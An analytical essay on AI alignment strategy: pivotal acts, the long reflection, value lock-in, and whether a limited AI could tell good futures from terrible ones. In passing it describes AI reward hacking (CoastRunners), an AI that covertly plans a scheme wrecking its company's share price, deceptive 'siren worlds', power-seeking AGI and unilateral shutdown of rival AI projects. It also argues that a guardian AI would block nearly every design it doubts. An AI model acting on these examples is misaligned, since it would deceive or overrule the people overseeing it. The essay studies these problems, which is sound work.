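# Could a limited AI tell a good future from a terrible one? Pivotal acts, the long reflection and the recognition of human values

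## Pivotal acts, the long reflection and value lock-in

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Many people in the field expect someone will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. They fear that a carelessly built AGI could kill everyone, or leave humanity with no say over its own future. So they have had to ask what the first AGI that works as intended should do.

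One answer is for the builders to give a powerful AI a full account of what is good and have it bring that about. The other answer has two stages. First, a limited AI, meaning a powerful system that does one bounded task as its makers intend, removes the immediate danger, for example by making it impossible for anyone to build an unsafe AI. Then people take as long as they need to decide what the future should be. The large action in the first stage is usually called a pivotal act, and the period of thought in the second is called the long reflection.

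The two-stage strategy is attractive because nobody has to settle ethics during an emergency. But the limited AI has no full account of human values, so it may be unable to tell whether the people it has rescued are heading towards a good future or a terrible one.

### The bounded task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the term "pivotal act". The entry on the web forum LessWrong defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. This definition is deliberately strict. Under a looser one, a researcher could present a paper on robotic cars and unemployed truckers as work against human extinction, because unemployment might slow growth, slow growth might make countries more hostile, and hostile countries might race each other to build AI. Even if every step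 in that argument were true, the paper would change almost nothing.

The same entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a catastrophe. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal. A joker that stopped anyone from ever drawing an ace would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. Shutting down every rival AI project, which many writers treat as the standard pivotal act, looks much like that joker if the shutdown is permanent, and its worth depends on what people do afterwards.

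Yudkowsky (2016) reported in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in systems of this limited kind. His sample task was to paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, contrasts such a system with a "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Bostrom calls the limited kind a "Genie".

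Several things might make the genie easier to build safely. It can stop and ask its users what they mean when it detects that an order is ambiguous. Its task ends, so its goal doesn't reward ever more effort. It needs only enough power to do that task. Its makers also have less to explain. Telling a machine to "cure cancer" without killing patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything that matters. Arbital describes this as reducing the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

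In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky described the advantage this way: builders who worry about what a powerful search might turn up can choose not to run it, which is easier than making sure it returns the right answer. He also listed obstacles. Extra power is useful for nearly any goal, so builders would have to suppress power-seeking throughout the system. The system may also be able to derive an ability they leave out from its more general abilities.

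A genie also creates a moral hazard, because its users may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they give it orders. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have any special power over other people.

In a discussion under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky explained that a genie, by design, does not forecast where its orders will lead over a million years. The orders do good only if the people who chose them have correctly linked short-term steps to long-term results. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that this puts a human into every medium-term and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts what its users would tell it to do. Yudkowsky thought such predictions much harder to get right than Christiano did. He argued that a cautious genie could make a burrito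 with no idea what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on human society. In *AGI Ruin*, he likewise said he would settle for an AI that could carry out some pivotal feat of engineering without a near-certainty of killing everyone. He was not demanding that it be aligned on exact human values or have satisfactory arguments about moral dilemmas.

### From the emergency to the long reflection

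MIRI (2017) set out how the stages fit together. It reasoned backwards from a good outcome; in the order in which the events would happen, the sequence runs:

1. Developers build a "minimal aligned AGI", which has the fewest capabilities that will do the job.
2. They use it to develop a technology that ends the acute risk period, the time in which AGI might destroy humanity at short notice.
3. A stable period follows, in which decision-makers improve their judgment and researchers solve the full alignment problem for autonomous systems.
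4. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about.

The order matters because, as MIRI put it, there was "very little we can say with confidence" about what a desirable long-term outcome looks like. Rushing to lock in one conception would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes in both defining the goal and carrying it out. MIRI also wanted the first system to be controlled by a project with tight security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, and it believed that no existing project met all its conditions. Some readers mistook the list for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not the amount of alignment work. MIRI has since changed course. MIRI (2025) told donors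 that their money had led first to alignment research and more recently to governance work and a book.

Philosophers reached the second stage by starting instead from doubt about their own moral views. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, liked to cite Aristotle, who was morally serious, very clever and ahead of his time on many issues, but still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill concluded that people today are probably making mistakes just as deep. *Quotes about the long reflection* collects his remarks from two interviews, including the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). He proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to roughly zero, then keep as many options open as it can while studying what is of value, with perhaps ten billion people debating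 for 10,000 years. At another point he suggested a million years. He compared spending 10,000 years on this, for a civilisation that may last billions, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

Ord made the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security* quotes from his book. Humanity would first reach existential security, meaning that the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then hold the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord describes people who are past the danger as "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us".

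MacAskill said that if engineers had obedient AIs running the economy, telling those AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He thinks so even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts for such a system to find. He would have the AIs do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the judgment of right and wrong, or at least passed it to machines only gradually and over a very long time.

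MIRI and MacAskill wanted a quiet period for somewhat different purposes. MIRI expected researchers to spend part of it solving the technical problem of aligning fully autonomous systems. MacAskill assumed that engineers had already got their machines under control, and wanted the time to work out what the machines should be for. A limited AI that provided enough time for the technical work might not provide enough for the moral work.

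### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The LessWrong entry gives an example of the first stage. Engineers have a limited AI that can invent and deploy molecular machinery, and they have barred it from modelling human minds in any great detail. They order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The engineers then upload fifty researchers, running software copies of their brains at 10,000 times normal speed.

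The researchers live through a little more than 27 years for every day that passes outside. After one outside year, each has lived 10,000 subjective years, and the group has done half a million years of work combined. The example doesn't address how they would sustain themselves or keep getting along.

The act counts as pivotal because it greatly changes humanity's odds of survival. Without it, the same fifty people would be racing every other AI project at equal speed, with little time to check their work. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail, and the act doesn't decide any questions about values.

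The fifty uploads would match the 10,000 years that MacAskill had in mind for the long reflection, but he imagined ten billion people taking part. Their debate would run to 100 trillion person-years, 200 million times as much thought as the uploads could manage. Fifty people chosen for their skill at alignment research would also not be representative of humanity's moral opinions.

Someone also has to look after the simulated researchers. The copies must be sane, and Arbital lists as an unsolved problem how to tell an AI what makes a simulated brain accurate enough not to be "crazy or psychotic". Whoever controls the computers can pause, edit or delete the researchers, and an intruder with access for one outside hour would have more than a year of their lives to interfere with. Meanwhile, rival developers outside will carry on unless someone has stopped them. When the researchers report their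 conclusions, other people must accept them and act on them faithfully. That could be difficult, because ten thousand years will have passed for the researchers, more than four times the span from Aristotle to the present, and only one year for everyone else.

The engineers might naturally give the limited AI the job of guarding the reflection. Its task would then grow from building one device to protecting a group of people and their conclusions for as long as the reflection lasts. It would have to distinguish repairs from tampering, and perhaps a researcher who has changed her own mind from one who has been manipulated. It is not obvious how it could do this, because its makers barred it from modelling human minds in detail.

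### What lock-in means

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions are so entrenched that later people cannot change them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced an interview with MacAskill by warning that a bad practice may be with us forever if we do not eliminate it now.

Slavery was entrenched but stopped short of lock-in. It lasted more than two thousand years after Aristotle and had able defenders for much of that time. But the defenders died, their successors heard other arguments, and abolition eventually won. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that abolition, like democracy, was a gain we could have lost. He thinks better arguments have some influence on what people believe, though a weak one, so he does not regard moral progress as a random walk.

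AI could remove even the weak pull. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. If it had obeyed faithfully, no later Greek could have argued it out of that goal, and it would not have died and left the decision to a gentler generation. The article therefore advises that the first AI should probably be a task-directed one. It reserves coherent extrapolated volition, a more ambitious target, for a second AI. Under this proposal of Yudkowsky's, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where their wishes agree.

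A limited AI doesn't directly repeat the Greeks' mistake, because nobody has told it what the future should be. Its users might still lock something in with its help, which is the moral hazard again. The two-stage strategy also requires some entrenchment, since the safeguard against unsafe AI has to last for thousands of years, even if some people sincerely want to remove it. A guardian would therefore have to permit some permanent arrangements and block others, and critics of the strategy argue that a limited AI would permit a bad one.

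### One act or many

Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher, agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction but objects to one actor bringing about all of it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes a hypothetical "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it.

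Critch's case rests on how people would react. A laboratory that intends to destroy everyone else's AI chips frightens its rivals, who then hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. It also has to recruit staff who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it for what they believe is the greater good. A process with many participants can change the world piece by piece. Critch argues that such a process is safer and more practical to attempt, but he does not predict that it would succeed.

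Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded milder because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters and what would happen to a country that refused to have its computers monitored. These questions are fair, though Critch had already set aside whether his example would be enough. They do not affect Critch's point about fear between laboratories, which holds for any group that announces such an intention.

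Critch's alternative changes who acts and how much any one of them can impose. Afterwards, some mixture of people and machines must still keep the peace while humanity decides what future it wants, perhaps for longer than recorded history. The machines will have been built for narrower work than that. What must they know about good and bad futures to play their part?

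## What it would mean to recognise a good future

The machines that guard humanity's reflection would not have to design the future that follows it. They might only have to recognise whether a future is good or bad once people propose it or start moving towards it. That sounds much easier, as tasting a soup is easier than cooking one. But "recognition" covers at least four tasks, and they are not equally hard. A machine might have to:

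- rank complete futures from best to worst
- veto the terrible ones
- judge whether the next step is acceptable, whatever lies beyond it
- notice that a case has no clear verdict

Three imagined futures illustrate the differences. The first is a free and varied society, where people disagree about how to live, can change their minds, and are sometimes unhappy. The second is a population of engineered contentment, where technicians have adjusted everyone's brain so that nobody wants anything else. The third is a vast population living on potatoes and piped music, where each life is just barely worth living. The simple rule that more total welfare is better implies that this third future could be the best, which philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion" because most people find it hard to accept.

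### Four tasks, three futures

Suppose someone could measure welfare on a scale where zero marks a life no better than not living at all. With invented figures, the three futures might look like this:

| Future | People | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and varied society | 10 billion | 60 | 600 billion |
| Engineered contentment | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion |
| Vast population | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |

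Anyone who judges a future by its average welfare will put engineered contentment first and the vast population last. Anyone who judges by total welfare will put the vast population first, with more than ten times the welfare of its nearest rival, and the free society last. People who think a life goes well only if the person living it has some say in it may prefer the free society regardless of the figures. To rank the futures correctly, a machine would therefore need the right rule for comparing them as well as the right numbers in the table.

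A veto requires less. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly distinguished two aims for AI. Minimalist alignment ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, while maximalist alignment aims at the correct or best scheme. He warned that a system could be safe and reliable and still leave people far from what is best.

A veto on extinction and mass torture would rule out none of the three futures. Nobody in the contented population suffers, and everyone in the vast population has a life at least barely worth living. To rule out engineered contentment, the builders would have to add a ban on altering what people want by changing their brains, and then explain why the ban doesn't cover antidepressants. A veto works well against futures that nearly everyone would call terrible, but the contented population is dangerous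 partly because many people wouldn't call it terrible.

Judging only the next step may not avoid these disputes. Suppose a city offers its residents a safe drug for despair, and most people approve. Later the city offers a milder version for boredom. Then parents start giving it to their children, who grow up seeing no reason to refuse a larger dose. A careful human judge might approve every step, even though the city's first residents would have been horrified by the population that resulted. The vast population could also arrive gradually, with each new family welcomed.

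Political philosophers similarly disagree about whether reformers need a picture of the ideal society. David Schmidtz thinks realistic ideals come from a "sober assessment of problems here and now". Cohen (2024), who shares most of Schmidtz's views, replied tentatively that this dismisses ideal theory too quickly, since thinking about ideals can also guide people in the real world. Schmidtz's approach suits evils that people can already see. Abolitionists didn't need a theory of the perfect society to know that slavery had to end. His approach helps less with the drug, because the city never has a problem for anyone to assess.

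A narrow judgment is enough for some purposes. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's motives need only combine to make it behave safely on the inputs it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. An AI could meet that standard with no opinion about potatoes and piped music. But the standard concerns only the AI's own misconduct, so it doesn't cover the story of the drug, in which the AI has done nothing wrong.

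Noticing that a case is unclear requires the least agreement about ethics. The rules for ranking the three futures conflict, and a machine could report the conflict without resolving it. But it would have to have learned several of the rules, because a machine that had learned only to add up welfare would classify all three cases as clear. It would also have to limit what it flags. Even the free society contains plenty that a sensitive machine might flag, from how people treat animals to what they teach their children, and people would soon ignore a machine that raised the alarm at every moral disagreement.

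### Is checking easier than producing?

The hope that a good future could be recognised often rests on a comparison with puzzles that are easier to check than to solve. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the plainest example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but anyone who has the two primes can confirm the answer in a split second. Internet security depends on this difference. Cook relates it to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less where people can easily check its answers.

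Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. This is weaker support for the comparison than it appears, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. For some other problems, checking is harder than producing a solution. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

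In practice, a customer who wants a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. A limited AI could likewise accept only futures that are plainly good. But it can't as easily ask for a different future, because people will be moving toward one for their own reasons. If the AI blocks everything it cannot verify, it will hold them in the few arrangements it already understands, which could also be a form of lock-in.

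With factoring, everyone agrees what counts as a correct answer. The closest equivalent for an AI's values may be the "driver's test" that Brown, Schneider and colleagues set out to design in *Value Alignment Verification*. It would let a person check, with as few questions as possible, whether a machine's behaviour matches that person's values. One case they analysed was an idealised human with an explicit reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. An examiner with such a formula knows what counts as a pass. Humanity has no agreed formula for scoring futures, so if someone marked the contented population as a pass, others could dispute that judgement but would have no agreed standard for correcting it.

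In discussing machines that learn from examples of good conduct, Gabriel considers the idea that people know a good future when they see it. He points out that somebody still has to choose the examples. That choice requires a moral judgment, which is easier to overlook because it is made at an earlier stage. If the machine learns from a moral expert, somebody must decide who the expert is, and if it learns from everyone's behaviour, somebody must decide whether the data should include sociopaths.

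An observer can also misjudge a future because facts that matter are hidden. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man called Alfred who wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot that aliens built, and it feels nothing. Alfred can recognise a happy puppy in general, but he is wrong about Doggo, and he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew. An observer of the contented population could make the same mistake on a much larger scale if its members were simulations with no experiences. Someone might also hide the facts deliberately, as in a "siren world", a terrible future built to look excellent to whoever judges it.

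The consequences may also lie too far ahead to check. Multiplying two primes fully checks a factorisation, but a judge of futures sees at most the beginning and must predict the rest. The free society is the hardest of the three to predict, because its members can change it. Engineered contentment might be much easier, since the engineers have removed the wish for change. A cautious AI that approved only what it could predict with confidence would therefore tend to favour locked-in futures over open ones, which is roughly the opposite of what its makers built it to do.

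### What would make a verdict correct

A machine recognises a good future only if its verdict matches real values, meaning whatever in fact makes a future good or bad. A proxy for those values can diverge from them. Gabriel recalls an AI that learned to get an excellent score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles collecting points, without ever finishing the race. The intended goal there was to finish the race, but people disagree about what the goal should be for a whole future.

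Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Instructions and intentions are mostly about what a machine should do next. The other four give roughly three standards for judging a future: what people want now, what they would want after reflection, and what is good whether they want it or not.

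If a good future is one that gives people what they want now, a machine could learn to recognise it largely by watching what people choose or asking them. But Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that behaviour reveals little about what people want in situations they rarely face. The second problem applies here because nobody has ever faced a choice between complete futures.

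People also adapt their wants to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has had little opportunity and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone more fortunate. A society engineered to be content is the extreme case. Its members would call it perfect because the engineers made sure they would, but the people who lived before the engineering might be horrified and refuse it. The machine has to decide which group's preferences count, and it can't settle that by observing them.

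Gabriel sees more promise in interests, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. People from different cultures agree about these to a fair extent. A machine that tracked them would detect that the contented population lacks autonomy, however happy its members say they are. But a list of interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether to count people who are not yet born. Without answers to both questions, the machine cannot compare ten billion good lives with ten trillion poor ones.

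**What people would want after reflection.** Carlsmith calls the philosophical version of this view "idealizing subjectivism". On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would value it after some ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. In one of his examples, Cindy wants to raise average welfare, but would switch to raising the total if she learned more about the odd implications of caring about averages. She would then rank the vast population first instead of last.

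A machine that used this standard would have to predict where reflection leads and know which process of reflection is the right one. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a right one. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines and computes something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe insists that choosing it would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

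The values someone reaches through reflection may also depend on which experiences they have and in what order. Someone who meets a friend with a taste for Stoic philosophy may read Seneca, move to another state and end up with values that a different friend would never have led them to. Carlsmith suspects that this path-dependence could survive even if everyone eventually read every book and had every experience, because the order might still matter. He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading it, since an altruist might call its effect brainwashing before reading it but would call it insight afterwards.

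Carlsmith imagines bliss-inducing machines whose users regularly come to believe that time in them is the highest good. If ideal reflection includes trying the machines, it may approve a future of engineered contentment. If it excludes them, someone had to decide that their effect is a distortion, which is already a judgment about whether such contentment is good.

One might hope to choose the process without making such judgments. Carlsmith examines three ways of doing so:

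- The process could simply supply all the facts. But facts alone don't tell people how to settle conflicts between things they want for their own sake.
- People could use whatever process they favour now. They may be torn between several, though, and this gives them no way to discover that they chose badly.
- People could use the process that they would choose after reflection. That is circular, like telling a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. It also excludes very little, because someone whom a brainwasher has turned into a fanatic may sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

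He allows that different processes might all lead to similar values, but nobody knows whether they would. The same difficulty applies to coherent extrapolated volition and other schemes that defer to idealised people.

A good future might be one that is **good whether or not people want it**. If there are moral truths of this kind, the machine has something definite to find, and people's wishes are at best evidence of it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine a reason to doubt that evidence. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolution may have worked like the pill. It shaped people's values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce,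 which need not have anything to do with moral truth.

The most ambitious form of the argument implies that recognition is hopeless. A machine that learned from human judgments would be learning from people who have no access to the moral truth. Telling it to follow "the true moral theory" wouldn't help much, because the decision to give that instruction also rests on a human value judgment. Dale and Saad don't endorse this conclusion. They regard arguments against all our values at once as arguably the least plausible kind, and they note that narrower arguments may leave people room to correct their mistakes. If human values are only slightly wrong, a machine that follows them may still produce a tolerable future.

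The argument could still upset any ranking of the three futures. Most people recoil from the vast population, perhaps because they see something true about it, or perhaps because they inherited minds that cannot picture the difference between ten billion lives and ten trillion. A machine that had learned only from their reactions could not tell which explanation was right.

### If no fact settles the matter

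Perhaps none of the three candidates yields a single answer, because people's present wishes conflict, their reflection leads to several places, and there is no moral truth to correct them. In that case, a machine that produced a complete ranking of futures would have made part of it up, however intelligent it was. Carlsmith comes close to this position about his own values. He would treat his idealised selves as advisers whose advice he can refuse, and he thinks that some choices about what to value create an answer where none existed. If so, people would have to make those choices themselves, and a machine could not make them by forecasting the result.

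This doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. A machine wouldn't need to know which of these selves is right to veto a future they all reject, and it could also report where they disagree. It is therefore more likely to succeed at vetoing futures and noticing unclear cases than at ranking futures, and the first two tasks don't require settling the philosophical argument first.

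Gabriel reaches a similarly modest position through a political argument. In practice, he argues, an AI has to align with beliefs about value, since nobody can align it directly with value itself. People hold a variety of reasonable beliefs, so the task is to find fair principles that they can endorse despite their differences. Applied to the contented population, this would mean that a machine has to judge whether people agreed to their future on fair terms, rather than whether contentment is best. That is easier to investigate, but less useful for identifying a bad future that everyone has freely chosen.

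### The teddy bears and the imperfect copies

Some cases are unclear even to a person with firm moral views and all the currently available facts. Stuart Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, imagines one in which engineers train an AI to run a company and raise its share price. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. The public objects, the government bans further production, and the company closes. But the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which gives them prestige. The bears also turn out to be supportive listeners and very good at running their owners' social media accounts. The AI had planned all of this.

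Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. His own reaction is that he needs more time and information, and he hopes readers will share it. He describes what happens as "model splintering", which means that the concepts used to define a goal break down in a new situation. The AI's goal breaks down when the AI destroys the share price and rewards the shareholders in another way. This is surprising but not morally puzzling, because an accountant could try to compare the value of a bear with the value of the lost shares.

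The morality of making the bears is much less clear. People will compare it to keeping pets, employing servants, or other uses of human tissue, and their verdict may depend on which comparison they think of first. This is another example of path-dependence. Armstrong still thinks people handle such cases better than a machine might. For instance, they rarely conclude that morality requires them to hack the stock ticker. He thinks that when people do go badly wrong, they are more likely than AIs to become actively evil and less likely to be lethally indifferent.

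Armstrong calls cases like this "morally underdefined", because people's existing values don't yet determine an answer. The bears are a mild example. He also imagines a society that can copy human brains into computers, but only imperfectly. The copies would escape death and perhaps most suffering, but they might lose their memories after a year of experienced time and have to look them up as stored pictures and videos. Their personalities might change radically, or someone might manipulate them too subtly for them to notice. The copies could also reproduce, provided that each new mind took at most half of its values from its parents. It is unclear what a democracy of such minds would look like, or whether anyone would want to live in it.

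These questions could arise early in the two-stage strategy. If the uploads of the fifty researchers were slightly flawed, the engineers would face Armstrong's problem before the reflection began.

Noticing the problem gives everyone a reason to wait, but while they wait, people who might have escaped death as copies will die. Armstrong asks whether people would accept a one per cent higher risk of extinction to avoid imperfect copies or the repugnant conclusion. A machine that can only report that the case is unclear does not answer his question.

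### Humans in the service of ants

In these examples, people can at least see what puzzles them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a case where those giving the instructions lack the concepts to do even that. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans.

In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, because ants understand these tasks. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could ask them to, so when a disease arrives the colonies collapse. In the next version, the humans have more freedom and strongly want the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals beside the colonies and kill them there, usually before they can do harm. The ants have no concept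 of a farm, so they don't understand this. If they did, they would think it worse than having no humans at all.

Various restrictions on the humans prevent the farms but cause other failures. If the humans may study but must keep to their old tasks, they identify the deadly fungus and do nothing about it. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. If they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, they steer infected ants away from the colony, but this is not enough without an antifungal drug, which remains forbidden. Conitzer then lets the humans do anything except alter the ants' way of life. The ants stay on Earth, not knowing what a planet is, while the humans fill other planets with laboratories to defend this one species.

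In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question makes sense, because an ant that could understand the proposal would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

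The ants cannot rank futures, and they could not have vetoed the farms because they could not conceive of them. They also wouldn't notice that a case was unclear. A person who hears about the teddy bears feels uneasy and asks for time, but an ant beside a newly released anteater has no warning that the arrangement needs thought.

Conitzer's analogy concerns an AI that is to people roughly what people are to ants, and he recognises that many researchers have something weaker in mind. He thinks people might be able to learn to understand anything important that such a machine discovered, but he sees no reason to be confident of this. He suggests that quantum physics, which people still find hard to picture after a century, may already be near the limit of what they can understand. A limited AI might be far better than people at engineering and no better at anything else. If so, its users could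 still follow most of what it did, and the analogy would be much less convincing.

The limited AI could itself end up as the ant. Its makers would give it the concepts of their own time, and perhaps deliberately few about human minds. People would then spend thousands of years thinking about what is good, and might come to want a future that nobody could have described when the project began. The guard would have to judge that future with its original concepts. It might mistake a wonderful future for an anteater farm, or let a real anteater farm through because it matched no danger the guard knew.

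## The argument that a limited AI would allow a bad lock-in

The argument that nobody could trust a limited AI to judge futures has five premises:

1. What the AI does, either in its one large action or later as a guardian, affects which systems and institutions come to control the future.
2. Some of those systems and institutions would lead to a terrible lock-in, and others to a good future.
3. To block the terrible ones and permit the good ones, the AI must tell them apart.
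4. To tell them apart, it must know more about real values than its task required.
5. A limited AI doesn't know this.

The AI would therefore let some terrible lock-ins through, block some good futures, or block everything.

An ignorant AI could also get every decision right by luck, so the premises can show at most that nobody should rely on such an AI. It is more likely to get one decision right by luck than a hundred, which is one reason it matters how long the AI stays in charge.

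### How much of this Armstrong claims

Nobody seems to have set out all five premises together, but Armstrong comes closest. He argues that a powerful AI cannot avoid affecting the world, if only because people will react to knowing that it exists. It therefore has to trade some effects off against others, and which effects count as "large" or "dangerous" depends on human values. It must also be able to judge situations beyond ordinary human experience, even if only to avoid them. These claims supply most of premise 1 and much of premises 3 and 4.

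He also supports part of premise 2. He warns that people might create the vast population with lives barely worth living and only then discover an argument against adding up welfare. He doesn't say they couldn't go back. The reconstruction adds the permanent lock-in and the guardian who must block or permit each proposal.

Armstrong would probably reject premise 5. He thinks an AI that could safely use great power for even a modest task would already need to know so much about human preferences that there would be little left to add. If he is right, a limited AI is either dangerous at its own task or not very limited. The five premises assume that engineers have somehow built a safe one, and lead to the conclusion that it would still judge futures poorly. Someone could therefore disagree with Armstrong about tasks and still accept the argument about lock-in.

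In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) calls "value generalisation" vital for alignment. This is his newer name for extending values to situations where the old concepts fail. He also distinguishes an AI that knows which course people would think best from one that follows that course. This distinction makes premise 5 easier to defend. A limited AI that has read most of what people have written may know a great deal about their values, but its makers have given it a task, and the task does not require it to use that knowledge when it chooses between futures.

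### The two designs

Armstrong poses a test case for the view that a powerful AI could simply keep its effects small. The AI knows that its actions will lead to one AGI design being used instead of another. Both designs will take the world into unfamiliar territory. How should the AI deal with this?

He doesn't describe the designs, so suppose that engineers order a limited AI to build a factory for secure computer chips as quickly as possible. It can build at a northern site or a southern one, and the northern factory would open three weeks sooner. If it builds in the north, a nearby laboratory will get the first chips and deploy a system that offers everyone a slightly imperfect copy of their own brain, with a vote for every copy. If it builds in the south, a different laboratory will get the first chips and deploy a system that gives each child a lifelong adviser that is kind, well informed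 and very hard to disagree with.

An AI that considered only its task would build in the north. It would have followed its instructions exactly, and a construction schedule would have determined what kind of society people live in for the next million years. Tossing a coin would be no better. Refusing to build might not help either, because one of the laboratories could still finish first with ordinary chips, and the danger the factory was meant to remove would continue.

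To choose on better grounds, the AI would have to predict what each system would do and then judge the results. A powerful AI might be good at predicting. Judging is harder, because the AI would have to decide whether a person survives death as a copy with fading memories, and whether people are running their own lives if they have never won an argument with their adviser. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, would have the AI explain the choice to people and let them make it.

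Some pairs of designs would be much easier to judge. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* starts from the premise that power is useful for nearly any goal, and predicts that a badly built AGI would kill everyone and probably create nothing of significant value. A limited AI might recognise such a design by its attempts to gather power, without having any opinion about ethics. But the northern and southern systems could both pass this check, and one of them might still lead to a terrible lock-in.

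### What each mistake costs

Suppose first that the AI can consider one design at a time and either permit it or block it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The design would lead to a good future | The design would lead to a terrible lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI permits it** | People get the good future. | People get the terrible future and cannot undo it. |
| **The AI blocks it** | People lose the good future, or wait for it while some of them die. | People escape, but lose time and may never learn what they escaped. |

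Wrongly permitting a terrible lock-in is worse than wrongly blocking a good design, because people would have no later chance to correct it. If the AI blocks a good design, they may still be able to persuade it or propose something similar later. This seems to favour an AI that blocks any design it doubts.

How much doubt should lead the AI to block a design depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that a design leads to a terrible lock-in, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the loss from blocking a design that would have been good. The expected loss is *pL* from permitting the design and (1 − *p*)*D* from blocking it, so the AI should block whenever *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). If a terrible lock-in is 99 times as bad as losing or delaying a good future, the AI should block any design with more than a one per cent chance of being terrible. It could rarely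 be 99 per cent sure that a society unlike any that has existed would not be terrible, so it would block nearly everything.

The AI also needs some knowledge of values to set *L* and *D*. It has to know how bad the lock-in would be compared with, say, another century in which people die of old age. If it sets *L* too low, it will allow proposals that are too risky, and if it sets *L* too high, it will block every proposal. The makers could choose the figures themselves, but they would have to do so before anyone knew what the proposals were. *D* also depends on how long a block lasts, because a permanent block would mean that people never get the good future.

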